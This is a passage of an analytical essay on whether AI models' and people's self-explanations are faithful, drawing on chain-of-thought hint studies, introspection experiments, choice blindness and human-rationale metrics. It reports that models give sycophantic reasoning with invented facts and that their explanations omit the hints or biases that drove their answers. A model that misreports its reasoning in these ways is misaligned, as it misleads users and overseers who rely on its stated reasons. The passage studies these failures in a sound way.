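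The researchers also looked at the reasoning behind sycophantic answers in the three open models. On factual questions, the reasoning most often supported a different answer, or none, and then abruptly concluded with the suggested one. Less often, it used invented facts or faulty arithmetic to reach the suggested answer. On questions of opinion, it tended to list only the advantages of the suggested side.

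Feng and colleagues call these justifications deceptive, but the texts don't establish any intent to deceive. A careful reader can notice an abrupt change of answer fairly easily. One-sided arguments on a matter of opinion are harder to catch, because there is no correct answer to compare them with.

When the suggestion didn't sway the model's answer, the reasoning usually didn't mention it either. A reader who sees no reference to the professor therefore can't tell whether the suggestion affected the answer.

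### Is leaving out a cue unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a short text cannot include everything that influenced a large network. Leaving out a hint may make the text incomplete without making it unfaithful.

Researchers first confirmed the usual result on three small models: at least 80% of the answers that switched to the hint came with no mention of it. They then sampled many chains of thought for each question. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 chains of thought mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the two Llama models. When the hint was in metadata or marked by black squares, extra samples hardly raised that chance.

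A hint can have part of its effect on a model's answer by changing the model's reasoning, even if that reasoning never mentions the hint. Leaving out the hint therefore doesn't show that the stated reasoning had no influence on the answer.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. By Barez and colleagues' standard, a text is unfaithful if it leaves out a hint that changed the answer. The result with 16 samples is also little help to someone who reads only one.

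### Predicting the model's other answers

Another way to judge a self-explanation is by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) proposed this test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, partly because they expected hint tests to become useless as models stopped being swayed by hints. The Redwood rerun suggests this has not happened yet.

In their experiment, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees that answer and the description of a similar patient, who differs in one or two features. It predicts what the first model will say about the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is:

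- gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, or a third.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37% when averaged over five predictors. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that explanations generally made judges less likely to assume that a model would stick to its original answer.

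An explanation could help with prediction just by giving sensible reasons for the answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The gains in prediction fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. They interpret this difference, which appeared in all five model families, as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outside observer lacks. But explanations from models without such access still provided about nine tenths of the benefit.

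A self-explanation can do well on this test and still omit a cue. Suppose a model decides on loans mainly by income but also favours formal writing, and its explanation mentions only income. The test includes 100 similar applications, and in five of them only a change of tone affects the decision. The predictor gets 70 right without the explanation and 85 with it, but misses all five that depend on tone. The explanation has removed 15 of the predictor's 30 errors, a gain of 50%, which is higher than any of the 18 models achieved. If the test contained no changes of tone, the omission would not lower the score.

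In one dilemma given to GPT-5.2, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Its explanation had not mentioned gender, and it misled all five predictors. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations were this misleading, even though explanations helped on average.

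The average gain can therefore coexist with the biases Arcuschin and colleagues found. A bias that changes three decisions in a hundred matters to those three applicants but has little effect on a predictor's overall accuracy.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer direct questions about whether a particular edit to the prompt would change their behaviour, using edits whose effects the researchers had already measured. The models became much better at this, and also at predicting whether removing a planted hint would change their answer, although their training had not included such hints. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results, so direct questions are the more promising approach so far, but the person asking has to suspect the right cue.

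## How accurately do people explain their own choices, and is that a fair standard for machines?

The NIST report proposes judging machines' explanations by how well people explain their own decisions. Psychologists have found evidence that people can be strikingly ignorant of why they made a decision, but also that they can explain their decisions with considerable accuracy.

### Reasons for choices that people never made

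The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case that people can be unaware of why they choose what they do in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers looked at four pairs of stockings in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but about 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

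Nisbett and Wilson found that people who had only heard an experiment described tended to guess the same reasons that its participants gave. The participants may have done what these observers did and inferred a likely reason from general beliefs about why people choose things. If so, their explanations did not depend on privileged access to their own thinking.

The position effect, like the wheel-of-fortune effect, is measured across a group, so it doesn't show which shoppers were wrong about themselves. If position had made no difference, about 25% of the shoppers would still have chosen the pair on the far right. More than half of those who chose it may therefore have been right to deny that position swayed them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) notes that Smith and Miller raised this kind of objection in 1978. Even so, position must have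 swayed at least 15% of the shoppers, and none of them said so.

In experiments on choice blindness, researchers can check people's explanations against the choices they made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and in the other cases they gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

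A listener would have had trouble spotting these false explanations. According to Šekrst and Geld, a later analysis found few systematic differences in wording between explanations of real choices and swapped ones. The researchers could expose the errors only because they had recorded the original choices themselves.

Choice blindness doesn't show that people invent all their reasons. A participant who explains choosing the wrong photograph has lost track of which face they picked, but may still know why they liked the faces they did pick. Šekrst and Geld also describe a 2021 study in which Rebouillat and colleagues used a brain–computer interface to study how people report their choices. The reports reflected both the participants' own decisions and the feedback they received, and false feedback had more influence when the internal evidence for a decision was weak.

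### Measuring what people know about their choices

In 2025, Morris, Carlson and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, reported much better self-knowledge. They studied choices in which people weigh several features, or attributes, of each option. The standard model of such a choice is:

- value of an option = sum of (weight of each attribute × the option's score on that attribute)

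Suppose someone choosing a home to rent gives size a weight of 0.8 and kitchen quality a weight of 0.2. Home A scores 1 for size and 0.5 for its kitchen, so its weighted total is 0.9. Home B scores 0.5 for size and 1 for its kitchen, so its total is 0.6, and the person picks A.

Each participant made 100 choices between two homes or two films, which varied on nine attributes. A computer model then estimated the attribute weights that best accounted for each participant's choices. Participants also reported how much they had cared about each attribute, and the researchers calculated the correlation between each person's reported and estimated weights.

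Some people use shortcuts instead of the standard model. They may decide by a single attribute, treat every attribute they care about as equally important, or consider only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. The researchers asked participants which of these three shortcuts they had used and checked the answers against their choices. Only 40% of participants weighed attributes in the standard way. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, so they probably underestimated how well people know their own methods.

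About 240 people in each study passed the researchers' checks. In two further studies, each observer saw all the choices of one earlier participant and tried to identify that person's weights and method, with a bonus for accuracy.

| Study | Average correlation | Average without people who used a single attribute | Average for observers | Participants who reported exactly the right method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
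| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 35% |
| Homes, new pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | not tested | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 47% |

About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, and they could score close to 1 just by naming it. Excluding these people lowers the averages only slightly. People knew less about their method than about their weights, although random guessing would have identified the right method only 17% of the time.

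These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the homes study to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. Senior faculty gave the lowest predictions, averaging 0.32.

The participants' greater accuracy than the observers is limited evidence of privileged access. Participants might have inferred their weights from memories of similar decisions, or from beliefs about themselves such as "I would hate a small home", though people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. The choices also define the correct weights, so the computer model that analysed them is by definition more accurate than the participants. The comparison shows that people know more about their choices than another person can learn from seeing those choices, but not that they know something nobody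 could learn from outside.

People's accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the researchers' other measures, including questionnaires about how well people thought they understood themselves, reliably predicted who would be accurate. A person who sounds sure of their reasons is therefore not necessarily more accurate about them.

### Weighed reasons and unnoticed influences

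These findings are largely consistent if we separate reasons that people weigh from influences they don't notice. People choosing a home saw its size and kitchen quality in a table, had to wait seven seconds before answering, and were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. But shoppers comparing stockings had no reason to think about where each pair lay.

Šekrst and Geld trace a similar distinction to the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon. People can often report what they were already attending to during a task, but explaining why they made a decision may require an extra inference, which can be wrong. Asking for an explanation can also change the behaviour it is meant to explain. In a review of 94 studies, thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on task accuracy, whereas having to describe or explain one's thinking was associated with changes in performance.

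The homes study could not have detected a position effect like the one in the stockings study. The researchers randomised the order of the two homes and asked participants to weigh only the nine listed attributes. Someone who always took the first home when the two seemed equally good could have reported all nine weights perfectly and scored 1 without mentioning this habit.

This way of reconciling the evidence is plausible, but it compares separate experiments with different tasks. A better test would add an unnoticed influence to the choice between homes. Morris and colleagues suggest a similar test, which would use subtle visual cues known to change how people weigh attributes and then check whether participants can report the change. If participants could, the distinction between weighed reasons and unnoticed influences would be less sharp than it now appears.

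Most cognitive biases influence people without their noticing. Nobody who hears a slot machine's number before estimating an animal's gestation period treats that number as a reason for their estimate. But someone who turns down a fair bet may know that they were afraid of losing, and with social biases, people may notice an influence and not mention it. Still, people generally explain their choices least accurately when a bias is involved, so no single figure can describe how well they explain themselves. The average in the homes study was at least 0.80, while in the stocking study nobody named the cue.

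### The same test on language models

Researchers can give a language model nearly the same test. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini preferences that the models could not have learned from ordinary text. They created 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then trained the models on 50 of each character's choices without showing them the weights.

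After this training, the researchers estimated the weights behind each model's new choices. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the models had largely learned the preferences. The researchers also asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They did this in separate conversations, so the models could not look back at their own choices.

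The weights the models reported correlated with the weights they actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Versions without the new preferences gave reports that hardly matched those weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about condos can't explain the result.

The researchers next trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also raised the correlation for preferences that nobody had taught the models, with new characters and new kinds of decision, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

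A correlation of this size doesn't by itself show that the models have detailed information about their weights. If weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, a model that reported 50 for every positive weight and −50 for every negative one would reach a correlation of about 0.87. The figures don't show whether the trained models' reports roughly track the size of the weights but sometimes get the direction wrong, or capture little beyond the direction.

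Plunkett and colleagues say that the trained models are about as accurate as people, citing the human figure of 0.80. But 0.80 is the average of a separate correlation for each person, whereas the figures for the models pool the weights of all the characters. When Morris and colleagues analysed all the participants in the human study together, the relationship was weaker, at 0.65 (a standardised regression coefficient, on a similar scale to a correlation). On that comparison, the trained models look at least as good as people, and the untrained ones somewhat worse. The tasks still differ, since people were reporting their own preferences without practice and had to keep track of nine attributes.

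### Does a correct report require introspection?

A model can report correctly on itself without having examined itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for evidence of introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access, meaning that the report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone cannot account for. The other is second-order computation, meaning that the model must form a representation of its own processing. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number is unusually high could be very accurate, but it would fail the second condition because it doesn't monitor anything as its own state.

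Singh and colleagues then re-examined experiments that others had cited as evidence of introspection. In one, researchers showed a model sentences with labels calculated from its own internal activity, and the model learned to predict the labels for new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could do as well or better using only the representations of the input words, before the network had processed them in context. When they based the labels on an internal direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. The model therefore didn't need privileged access to its internal activity to succeed in the original experiment.

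Another experiment added a pattern that stood for a concept, such as "poetry", to the model's internal activity and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The pattern isn't in the input, but a model could succeed by detecting that something was odd, without identifying the cause as a change to its internal state. The researchers therefore added trials that left the network alone and used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often reported these prompted obsessions as injected thoughts. Even when the models could also answer that the prompt was responsible, they failed to tell the two kinds of interference apart.

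Singh and colleagues conclude that these experiments fail to demonstrate introspection in models, not that models are incapable of it. They call the study of random preferences the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. It largely meets the condition of privileged access, because the weights can't be inferred from the prompt or common sense. But an outsider could estimate them by asking the model for many choices, as the researchers did. The human study was stricter on this point, since its observers saw all the choices and still did worse than the participants.

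Whether the models meet the condition of second-order computation remains unresolved. Training on Macbeth's choices may also have taught the model a fact such as "Macbeth likes low ceilings", which it later recalls without examining how it decides. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and take no position on whether their models introspect.

The difference between recall and introspection often doesn't matter when judging an explanation. If the model does favour low ceilings and reports this, the report is correct whether it came from recall or introspection. The difference matters for influences that arise in a single case. A stored description of how the model usually estimates animal gestation periods would not include the effect of the number 49 that happened to be in this prompt. To report that effect, the model needs to be able to detect what influenced this particular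 answer, and the tests with random weights don't measure that ability.

### Identifying a state without explaining the decision

Researchers can also use a separate tool, such as Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, to put a model's internal states into words. The autoencoder has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. One turns a pattern of internal activity into a short English description, and the other tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction.

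Šekrst and Geld argue that accurately rebuilding a pattern from its description doesn't show that the description explains it correctly. They imagine a description stating that a pattern responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning those words may be enough to rebuild the pattern. The claim about softening bad news could then be false without lowering the score, which measures only how close the rebuilt pattern is to the original.

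Human reports have the same gap. You have good reason to believe someone who says coriander tastes of soap to them. If they add that this is why they left the restaurant early, they are making a claim about a cause, which is the kind of claim people get wrong. Participants in the homes study made this kind of claim when they reported how much weight they had given to what they thought about, and the study compared those weights with their actual choices.

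Researchers can check a causal claim about a model by changing its internal activity and observing the result. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers found internal activity that seemed to represent Texas. They replaced it with activity for California, and the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. The replacement showed how the activity affected the answer, which labeling it "Texas" would not have done.

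This criticism applies to the reconstruction score more than to Anthropic's researchers, who advise treating the descriptions as hypotheses and used other methods to check their main findings. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are hardest to find where the tool would be most useful, for example when a model might be hiding an objective. Their argument is mainly conceptual and doesn't show how often the descriptions are wrong. But it fits the results of Karvonen and colleagues' tests of similar tools, whose output usually mentioned the relevant part of a prompt but hardly ever identified it as a cause.

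### The case against a double standard

If people explain themselves imperfectly and we let them make decisions anyway, it may seem unfair to demand more of machines. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that many proposals for regulating AI set a higher standard for machines because their supporters overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer can give reasons for refusing an applicant, but hunches and first impressions also affect such decisions, and the officer may be mistaken about what mattered.

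Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation but dispute what form it should take. Suppose Mary stays at home on Saturday night because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. This explanation refers to her beliefs and desires, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. A complete list of her brain states would be far longer and of no use to her friends. Zerilli and colleagues think machine decisions call for explanations at a similar level, such as which factors counted most and what change would have led to a different result. In their view, people should not expect an account of the machine's inner workings.

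In 2018, a committee of the UK House of Lords said it was unacceptable to use AI for decisions with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system could explain them fully. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues object that such a rule could keep the most accurate systems out of medicine and finance, where the people who now make the decisions cannot fully explain them either.

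Most people probably need a plain reason for a decision more than technical detail about how it was made. A refused loan applicant can do more with "your debts are too high for your income" than with a diagram of a network. But that explanation is false if the debts had no effect on the decision, whether a loan officer or a program made it. Deciding how much detail to give doesn't determine how accurate the explanation has to be.

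Holding machines to the human standard would also demand very different things depending on the type of influence. People describe how they weigh attributes openly more accurately than the experts expected, and GPT-4o did not clearly match them without extra training, but human accuracy can be close to zero for cues that people don't notice. A model that acknowledged a planted hint in a quarter of its answers would do better than the shoppers, none of whom mentioned position, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Requiring machines only to match people would therefore be most lenient about hidden biases, which are among the main reasons people want explanations of decisions about loans or jobs.

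### Should machines explain more because they can?

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard with the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8 that crashed and killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to an automatic system, which then pushed the plane's nose down. Under the intentional stance, one could say that the system believed the nose was too high and decided to lower it. That description is true, but it omits the design flaw that investigators needed to find, the system's reliance on one sensor.

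Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that we sometimes explain people in this way too. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, we cite the disorder and don't look for a motive. But they see a practical difference, which is that engineers can inspect and change an algorithm far more easily than anyone can inspect or change a brain, and are responsible for what they design. Since both sides agree that important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible, machines should by default have to meet the higher standard.

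The crash shows that investigators need technical explanations when something goes wrong, but not that every refused applicant needs one. Much of the case against a double standard therefore still holds. The claim about feasibility is also weaker for a large language model than for a flight-control system. Engineers can read every number in the network, but they often can't say what particular connections do, even after tracing a bias to them.

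A better version of the feasibility argument relies on experiments instead of inspection. A bank can rerun a loan application through a model with one sentence changed, but it can't do the same with a loan officer who remembers the first version. So it is reasonable to expect a machine's stated reasons to pass tests that no human explanation has to, even if nobody understands the network.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some systems have no explanation in terms of beliefs. An image classifier might recognise dogs by a complicated combination of pixel values that people have no word for. We could not say what the classifier believes about dogs, so they conclude that only a technical explanation remains. This is a fair objection to the idea that human-style reasons are always available, but a formula that nobody can interpret explains little. The sensible response to such a system may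 be to test its behaviour thoroughly or keep it away from important decisions.

### Do people live up to the reasons they give?

Another reply to the case against a double standard is that the reasons people give influence their later decisions as well as describing past ones. A recruiter who says that an applicant lacked experience has made a commitment. If the recruiter then hires someone with even less experience, colleagues will object, so the recruiter has a motive to make later decisions fit the reason. Some philosophers call this mindshaping. By contrast, when a separate program produces explanations for an opaque model, those explanations have no effect on what the model does next.

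Choice-blindness research offers some support for this. In follow-up experiments, participants who had explained why they chose a face they had actually rejected tended to choose that face when they saw the same pair again. In another study, researchers misled people about their own answers to a political question. The resulting change in attitude could last at least a week, especially in people who had justified the false answer.

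The same results also show the weakness of the reply. The participants' explanations of their first choice remained false, and only their later behaviour changed to match them. A stated reason can therefore become a good guide to a person's future decisions while still being wrong about the decision it was meant to explain, so the recruiter's later consistency does not help the applicant who was already rejected.

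Commitment also does little to counter influences that nobody has noticed. A recruiter could apply the experience requirement conscientiously and still favour certain names among equally experienced applicants, without anyone seeing an inconsistency to object to. The evidence that people regulate themselves through commitment comes from judgments about faces and political attitudes, so it isn't clear how strongly experts such as judges and doctors do so.

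The contrast with machines is also weaker for language models than for systems with a separate explaining program. A language model's explanation of its answer stays in the conversation and can affect its later answers there, but it doesn't affect a new conversation unless someone carries it over. People's commitments last longer, and other people hold them to account. This is a reason to trust human explanations as promises about future conduct, but not a reason to think they describe past decisions more accurately.

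### Does it matter what is hidden?

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, is willing to grant that machines are as transparent as people, but argues that the nature of the hidden processes is what matters. Human ones evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, so we know roughly what kinds of decisions they produce. AI systems have different designs, goals and training data, and they change quickly. Two decision-makers could therefore be equally opaque even if one was much more likely to do something disastrous.

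Hill worries that AI will develop forms of discrimination that people haven't seen before and don't know to look for. Plausible explanations could make these harder to detect. Hill also gives the extreme example of an AI that carries out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips, which no person would choose to do, but the argument doesn't depend on that scenario.

There is some evidence that models have unfamiliar biases. In the tests described earlier, the wording of gains and losses moved models in the opposite direction from people, and two models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. Someone relying on experience with human loan officers might miss the first effect or misjudge its direction. These biases were mostly modest, so they are better evidence that machines can differ from people than that machines are more dangerous.

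Hill's account of human opacity is too reassuring. Morris and colleagues found that people differ enormously in how well they know their own reasons, and susceptibility to illusions varies between societies. Familiar human prejudices have also done great harm, so a hidden process isn't safe just because it's predictable. Machines may even be more uniform than people in one respect, since a single model applies the same bias to every customer, while a bank's loan officers have different prejudices that may partly cancel out.

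That uniformity makes checking more worthwhile, because one bias in a widely used model can affect far more people than one officer's prejudice. It also makes checking easier, because testers can examine the model once on thousands of cases. But Hill is right that familiarity matters, and says the higher standard would no longer be justified if AI changed as slowly as people do and had been as predictable for a long time. Current models are far from meeting those conditions. Even two versions of the same model can carry the effect of an anchor through different connections, so good explanations from one version are limited evidence about the next.

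## Can people supply the correct explanation, or judge which one is correct?

People explain their own choices least accurately when a bias is involved, yet researchers often rely on people to check explanations of models. Some researchers ask people to mark the reasons for an answer, then score a model's explanation by how well it matches those reasons. Others show people several explanations and ask which is best, or measure how well people use them. Either method would supply the missing ground truth if people knew how the model worked.

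### Collecting human rationales

A human rationale is the set of words or image regions that people mark as the reason for an answer. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, collected rationales for 1,100 photographs and 400 texts, with ten crowd workers marking each item. In each photograph, workers outlined the areas that explained the object named in its label. In each film review, they selected the words that explained why it was positive or negative. Each pixel or word received a weight from 0 to 1, which increased with the number of workers who chose it. In pictures of living things, workers tended to choose the face.

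The researchers then compared the result with a heat map of a model:

- error = average, over all pixels, of the gap between the heat map's weight and the human weight

An error of 0 means the two are identical. To correct for unsteady hands, the researchers also cut away everything outside the object's exact outline, so their answer key can never include the background as a reason, even if every worker marked it.

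For text, *ERASER* (2019) brings together datasets for tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews and answering questions, all with human rationales. It measures agreement with people separately from faithfulness. One common agreement score, token F1, combines two proportions:

- precision = words that both the explanation and people highlight ÷ words that the explanation highlights
- recall = words that both highlight ÷ words that people highlight
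- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If an explanation highlights 10 words, and 8 of them are among the 20 that people chose, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.4 and its token F1 is 0.53. A stricter score gives credit only for passages that overlap closely with a human one. The two scores can differ greatly. *Why do you think that?* (2020) lists a system for film reviews that scored 32.2 out of 100 on token F1 and 1.2 on the stricter score.

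Agreement also depends on whether developers trained the system to copy people. On a reading task in the same paper, training a system on human rationales as well as correct answers raised its agreement with human rationales (average token F1) from 20.9 to 45.0. Its task score rose only from 65.2 to 67.4.

### The watermark problem

Overlap with a human rationale is a misleading test when the model doesn't use the evidence that people would. Suppose a classifier detects pneumonia in chest scans by means of a watermark in the corner, because the hospital that prints the watermark treats most of the pneumonia patients. Doctors mark a region of 100 pixels in the lung as the reason for the diagnosis. A common way to score a heat map against that region is intersection over union (IoU):

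- IoU = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in either region

A faithful heat map covers the watermark and scores 0 because it shares no pixels with the doctors' region. An unfaithful heat map covers 100 pixels of lung, 80 of which are also in the doctors' region. The two regions together cover 120 pixels, so this map scores 80 ÷ 120, or 0.67. Anyone who used the score to measure faithfulness would choose the unfaithful map.

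In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) built a real model with a similar problem. It recognised handwritten digits by multiplying each pixel's brightness by a weight and adding up the results, so a list of those products explains its scores exactly. They tested this explanation with the Pointing Game, which checks whether the most important pixel lies within a box people have drawn around the object. The explanation passed on every image. They then changed the weights for the top-left pixel so that it always contributed most. The model's accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but its explanation, which was still exact, now failed on every image.

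This example is less damaging than it looks because the corner pixel added the same amount to the scores of all ten digits, so it never affected which digit the model chose. An explanation of why the model answered 7 instead of 1 should leave that pixel out.

Another of their experiments avoids this weakness. They altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, and an untrained network then labelled 99.96% of them correctly. The alterations determined the labels, but a person asked to mark the parts of a photograph that explained its label would have marked the object. So if a heat map of this network misses the object, that isn't evidence that the map is wrong.

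Wang and Wang conclude that researchers should attribute a mismatch with human reasons to the model and not to the explanation. This is too strong as a general rule, since a heat map of random pixels would also fail to match. A good match is also weak evidence that an explanation is correct. As they point out, a method that only traces the edges of objects would do well in the Pointing Game regardless of what the model was doing.

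Jacovi and Goldberg advise researchers testing faithfulness not to let people judge the quality of an explanation, and not to use human labels as the correct answer, because both practices bring in people's ideas about what the model ought to do. A test also has to work when the model is wrong. If the scan classifier labels a healthy lung as having pneumonia, there is no diseased region for doctors to mark.

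Their rule about labels is slightly too broad. *QUACKIE*, for instance, confirmed that the sentence a person would choose did influence the models. After a check like this, the evidence comes from the model, and the human label only determines what researchers test.

### What people leave out

A rationale can also be a poor record of why a person would give the answer. In *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, Tan (2021) notes that highlighted text is evidence for an answer but doesn't show how the evidence leads to it. In one example from a dataset, people decide whether a passage supports the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. Highlighting the sentence with the release date shows where the answer is, but a fuller explanation would add that "it" in that sentence refers to the album.

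People often fail to supply that missing step even when researchers ask them to write a full explanation. One annotator, asked to explain why a sentence about men in green hats at a festival implies that men are attending a festival, wrote only that the men are attending the festival.

The wording of the request also affects which words people highlight as the correct explanation. For film reviews, one research team asked for the most important words that would tell someone to see the film, while another asked for all the words that reflected the reviewer's sentiment. An explanation that highlights three decisive words might match the first team's annotations well but miss most of the second team's. When annotators look for personal attacks in online comments, they have nothing to highlight in a harmless one, although something in the model must have led it to classify the comment as harmless.

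Tan also draws on psychology to question whether people know the reasons at all. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain why. In admissions decisions, people may cite legitimate qualifications to justify a preference based on race. For some tasks, people can't reliably give the right answer, let alone the reason for it. A model that predicts which messages will become popular may use patterns that people don't recognise and so couldn't mark.

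Better instructions and more careful annotators would solve some of these problems, but not the watermark problem. Even if doctors marked the signs of pneumonia perfectly, the faithful heat map would still score 0.

### Using human reasons to test the model

Once researchers know that the heat map is faithful, comparing it with the doctors' region tests the classifier, and that score of 0 is a good reason not to use the classifier.

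In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan average such comparisons over many images to find models that are right for the wrong reasons. They trained two networks to recognise digits in pictures with a small coloured square in the corner. The square's colour indicated the digit in one network's training pictures and was random in the other's. Both networks were at least 98% accurate on test pictures where the colour matched the digit, so accuracy on those pictures did not reveal the difference between them.

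In the heat maps for the network that had seen random colours, the most important pixel was on the digit in 69.9% of the pictures. For the other network, it was on the digit in 4.8% and in the coloured square in 93.7%. The researchers could also confirm that this network relied on colour, because its accuracy fell from 99.6% to 46.1% when they made the colours random.

The scores are harder to interpret when several human rationales are reasonable. Bang and colleagues trained a network to detect smiles using photographs in which people with black hair smiled far more often than people with blond hair. Its most important pixel was never on the mouth. But for a network trained on balanced photographs, that pixel was on the mouth only 26.3% of the time, perhaps because cheeks and eyes also show a smile. They then trained three copies of a network on balanced photographs. All three were 92–93%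 accurate, but the most important pixel was on the mouth in 84% of pictures for one copy, 39% for another and 0.2% for the last, which relied mainly on the nose and the skin around it. Someone who accepted only the mouth as a reason would reject the last copy, although it was trained on the same balanced photographs and was nearly as accurate as the others.

An overlap score (IoU) depends on the heat-map method as well as on the model and the people. When Bang and colleagues scored 195 image classifiers, IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with one method, and from 0.1 to 0.6 with another that they applied to 150 of the classifiers. A low score could therefore be due to the method. Averaging over many images removes occasional errors in the heat maps, but not consistent ones. Bang and colleagues also warn that a model can use the right part of an image for the wrong reason, for instance by recognising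 apples only by their colour.

So researchers need to trust the explanation before they can test the model in this way, and they need to know how the model works before they can test the explanation. They knew how the model worked in the case of the coloured squares, but they don't for most models.

### Asking people to judge

People can also judge an explanation after seeing it. Mohseni and colleagues had 200 people rate heat maps from 1 to 10 for how well the AI explained the object in a picture. The ratings correlated at 0.43 with how closely the maps matched the earlier human rationales. Nobody gave any map less than 3, although several matched the rationales very poorly. The raters were also harsher on maps that missed part of the object than on maps that included background, which is a drawback if the purpose is to catch models that rely on the background.

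Researchers often test whether an explanation helps people with a task, instead of asking people to rate it. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) shows that people's prior beliefs can distort these tests too. Belief bias is another name for the content effect described earlier, in which a believable conclusion makes an argument seem more logical.

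In the main experiment, participants read a question and a passage from Wikipedia, and tried to predict which words a model would pick as its answer. Some saw the ten most important words highlighted. One group's highlights came from simple gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's output is to each word. Another's came from integrated gradients, the averaged version of this measure that EAP-IG also uses.

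Such tests usually use a model whose answers are mostly correct, so participants can predict them well by answering the question themselves and ignoring the explanation. González and colleagues therefore added a bad model, trained to pick the first appearance of the question's last word. The table shows the share of each model's answers that participants predicted correctly.

| Highlighting | Good model | Bad model |
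|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 16% |
| Simple gradients | 79% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 58% |

Participants saw the model's answer after every question, but those without highlights never worked out the bad model's simple rule. They gave the correct answer to the question 48% of the time and the model's answer only 16%. Both kinds of highlighting helped a lot, with integrated gradients doing better for the good model and simple gradients for the bad one.

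The ranking also changed in a second experiment, in which people saw highlights from two models and chose the one that would perform better in general. When choosing between the good model and the bad one, people were right 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with simple gradients, a difference that could be due to chance. When a mediocre model replaced the bad one, they were right 52% of the time with integrated gradients, barely better than guessing, and 85% with simple gradients.

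These experiments don't show which method is more faithful. In the comparison with the mediocre model, people complained in half of the comments on integrated gradients that the highlighted words were irrelevant, but González and colleagues acknowledge that the models may really have used those words. The results do show that a study with only a good model, or with one very good and one very bad model, can give the wrong idea of which method helps people most.

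### Reading one's own reasons into a heat map

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, offer an account of why prior beliefs matter so much. They propose that people start by assuming that an AI will decide as they would. When people see its heat map, they compare it with the maps they would draw themselves to justify each possible answer. If there are only two possible labels, quill and toaster, the theory comes down to a version of Bayes' rule:

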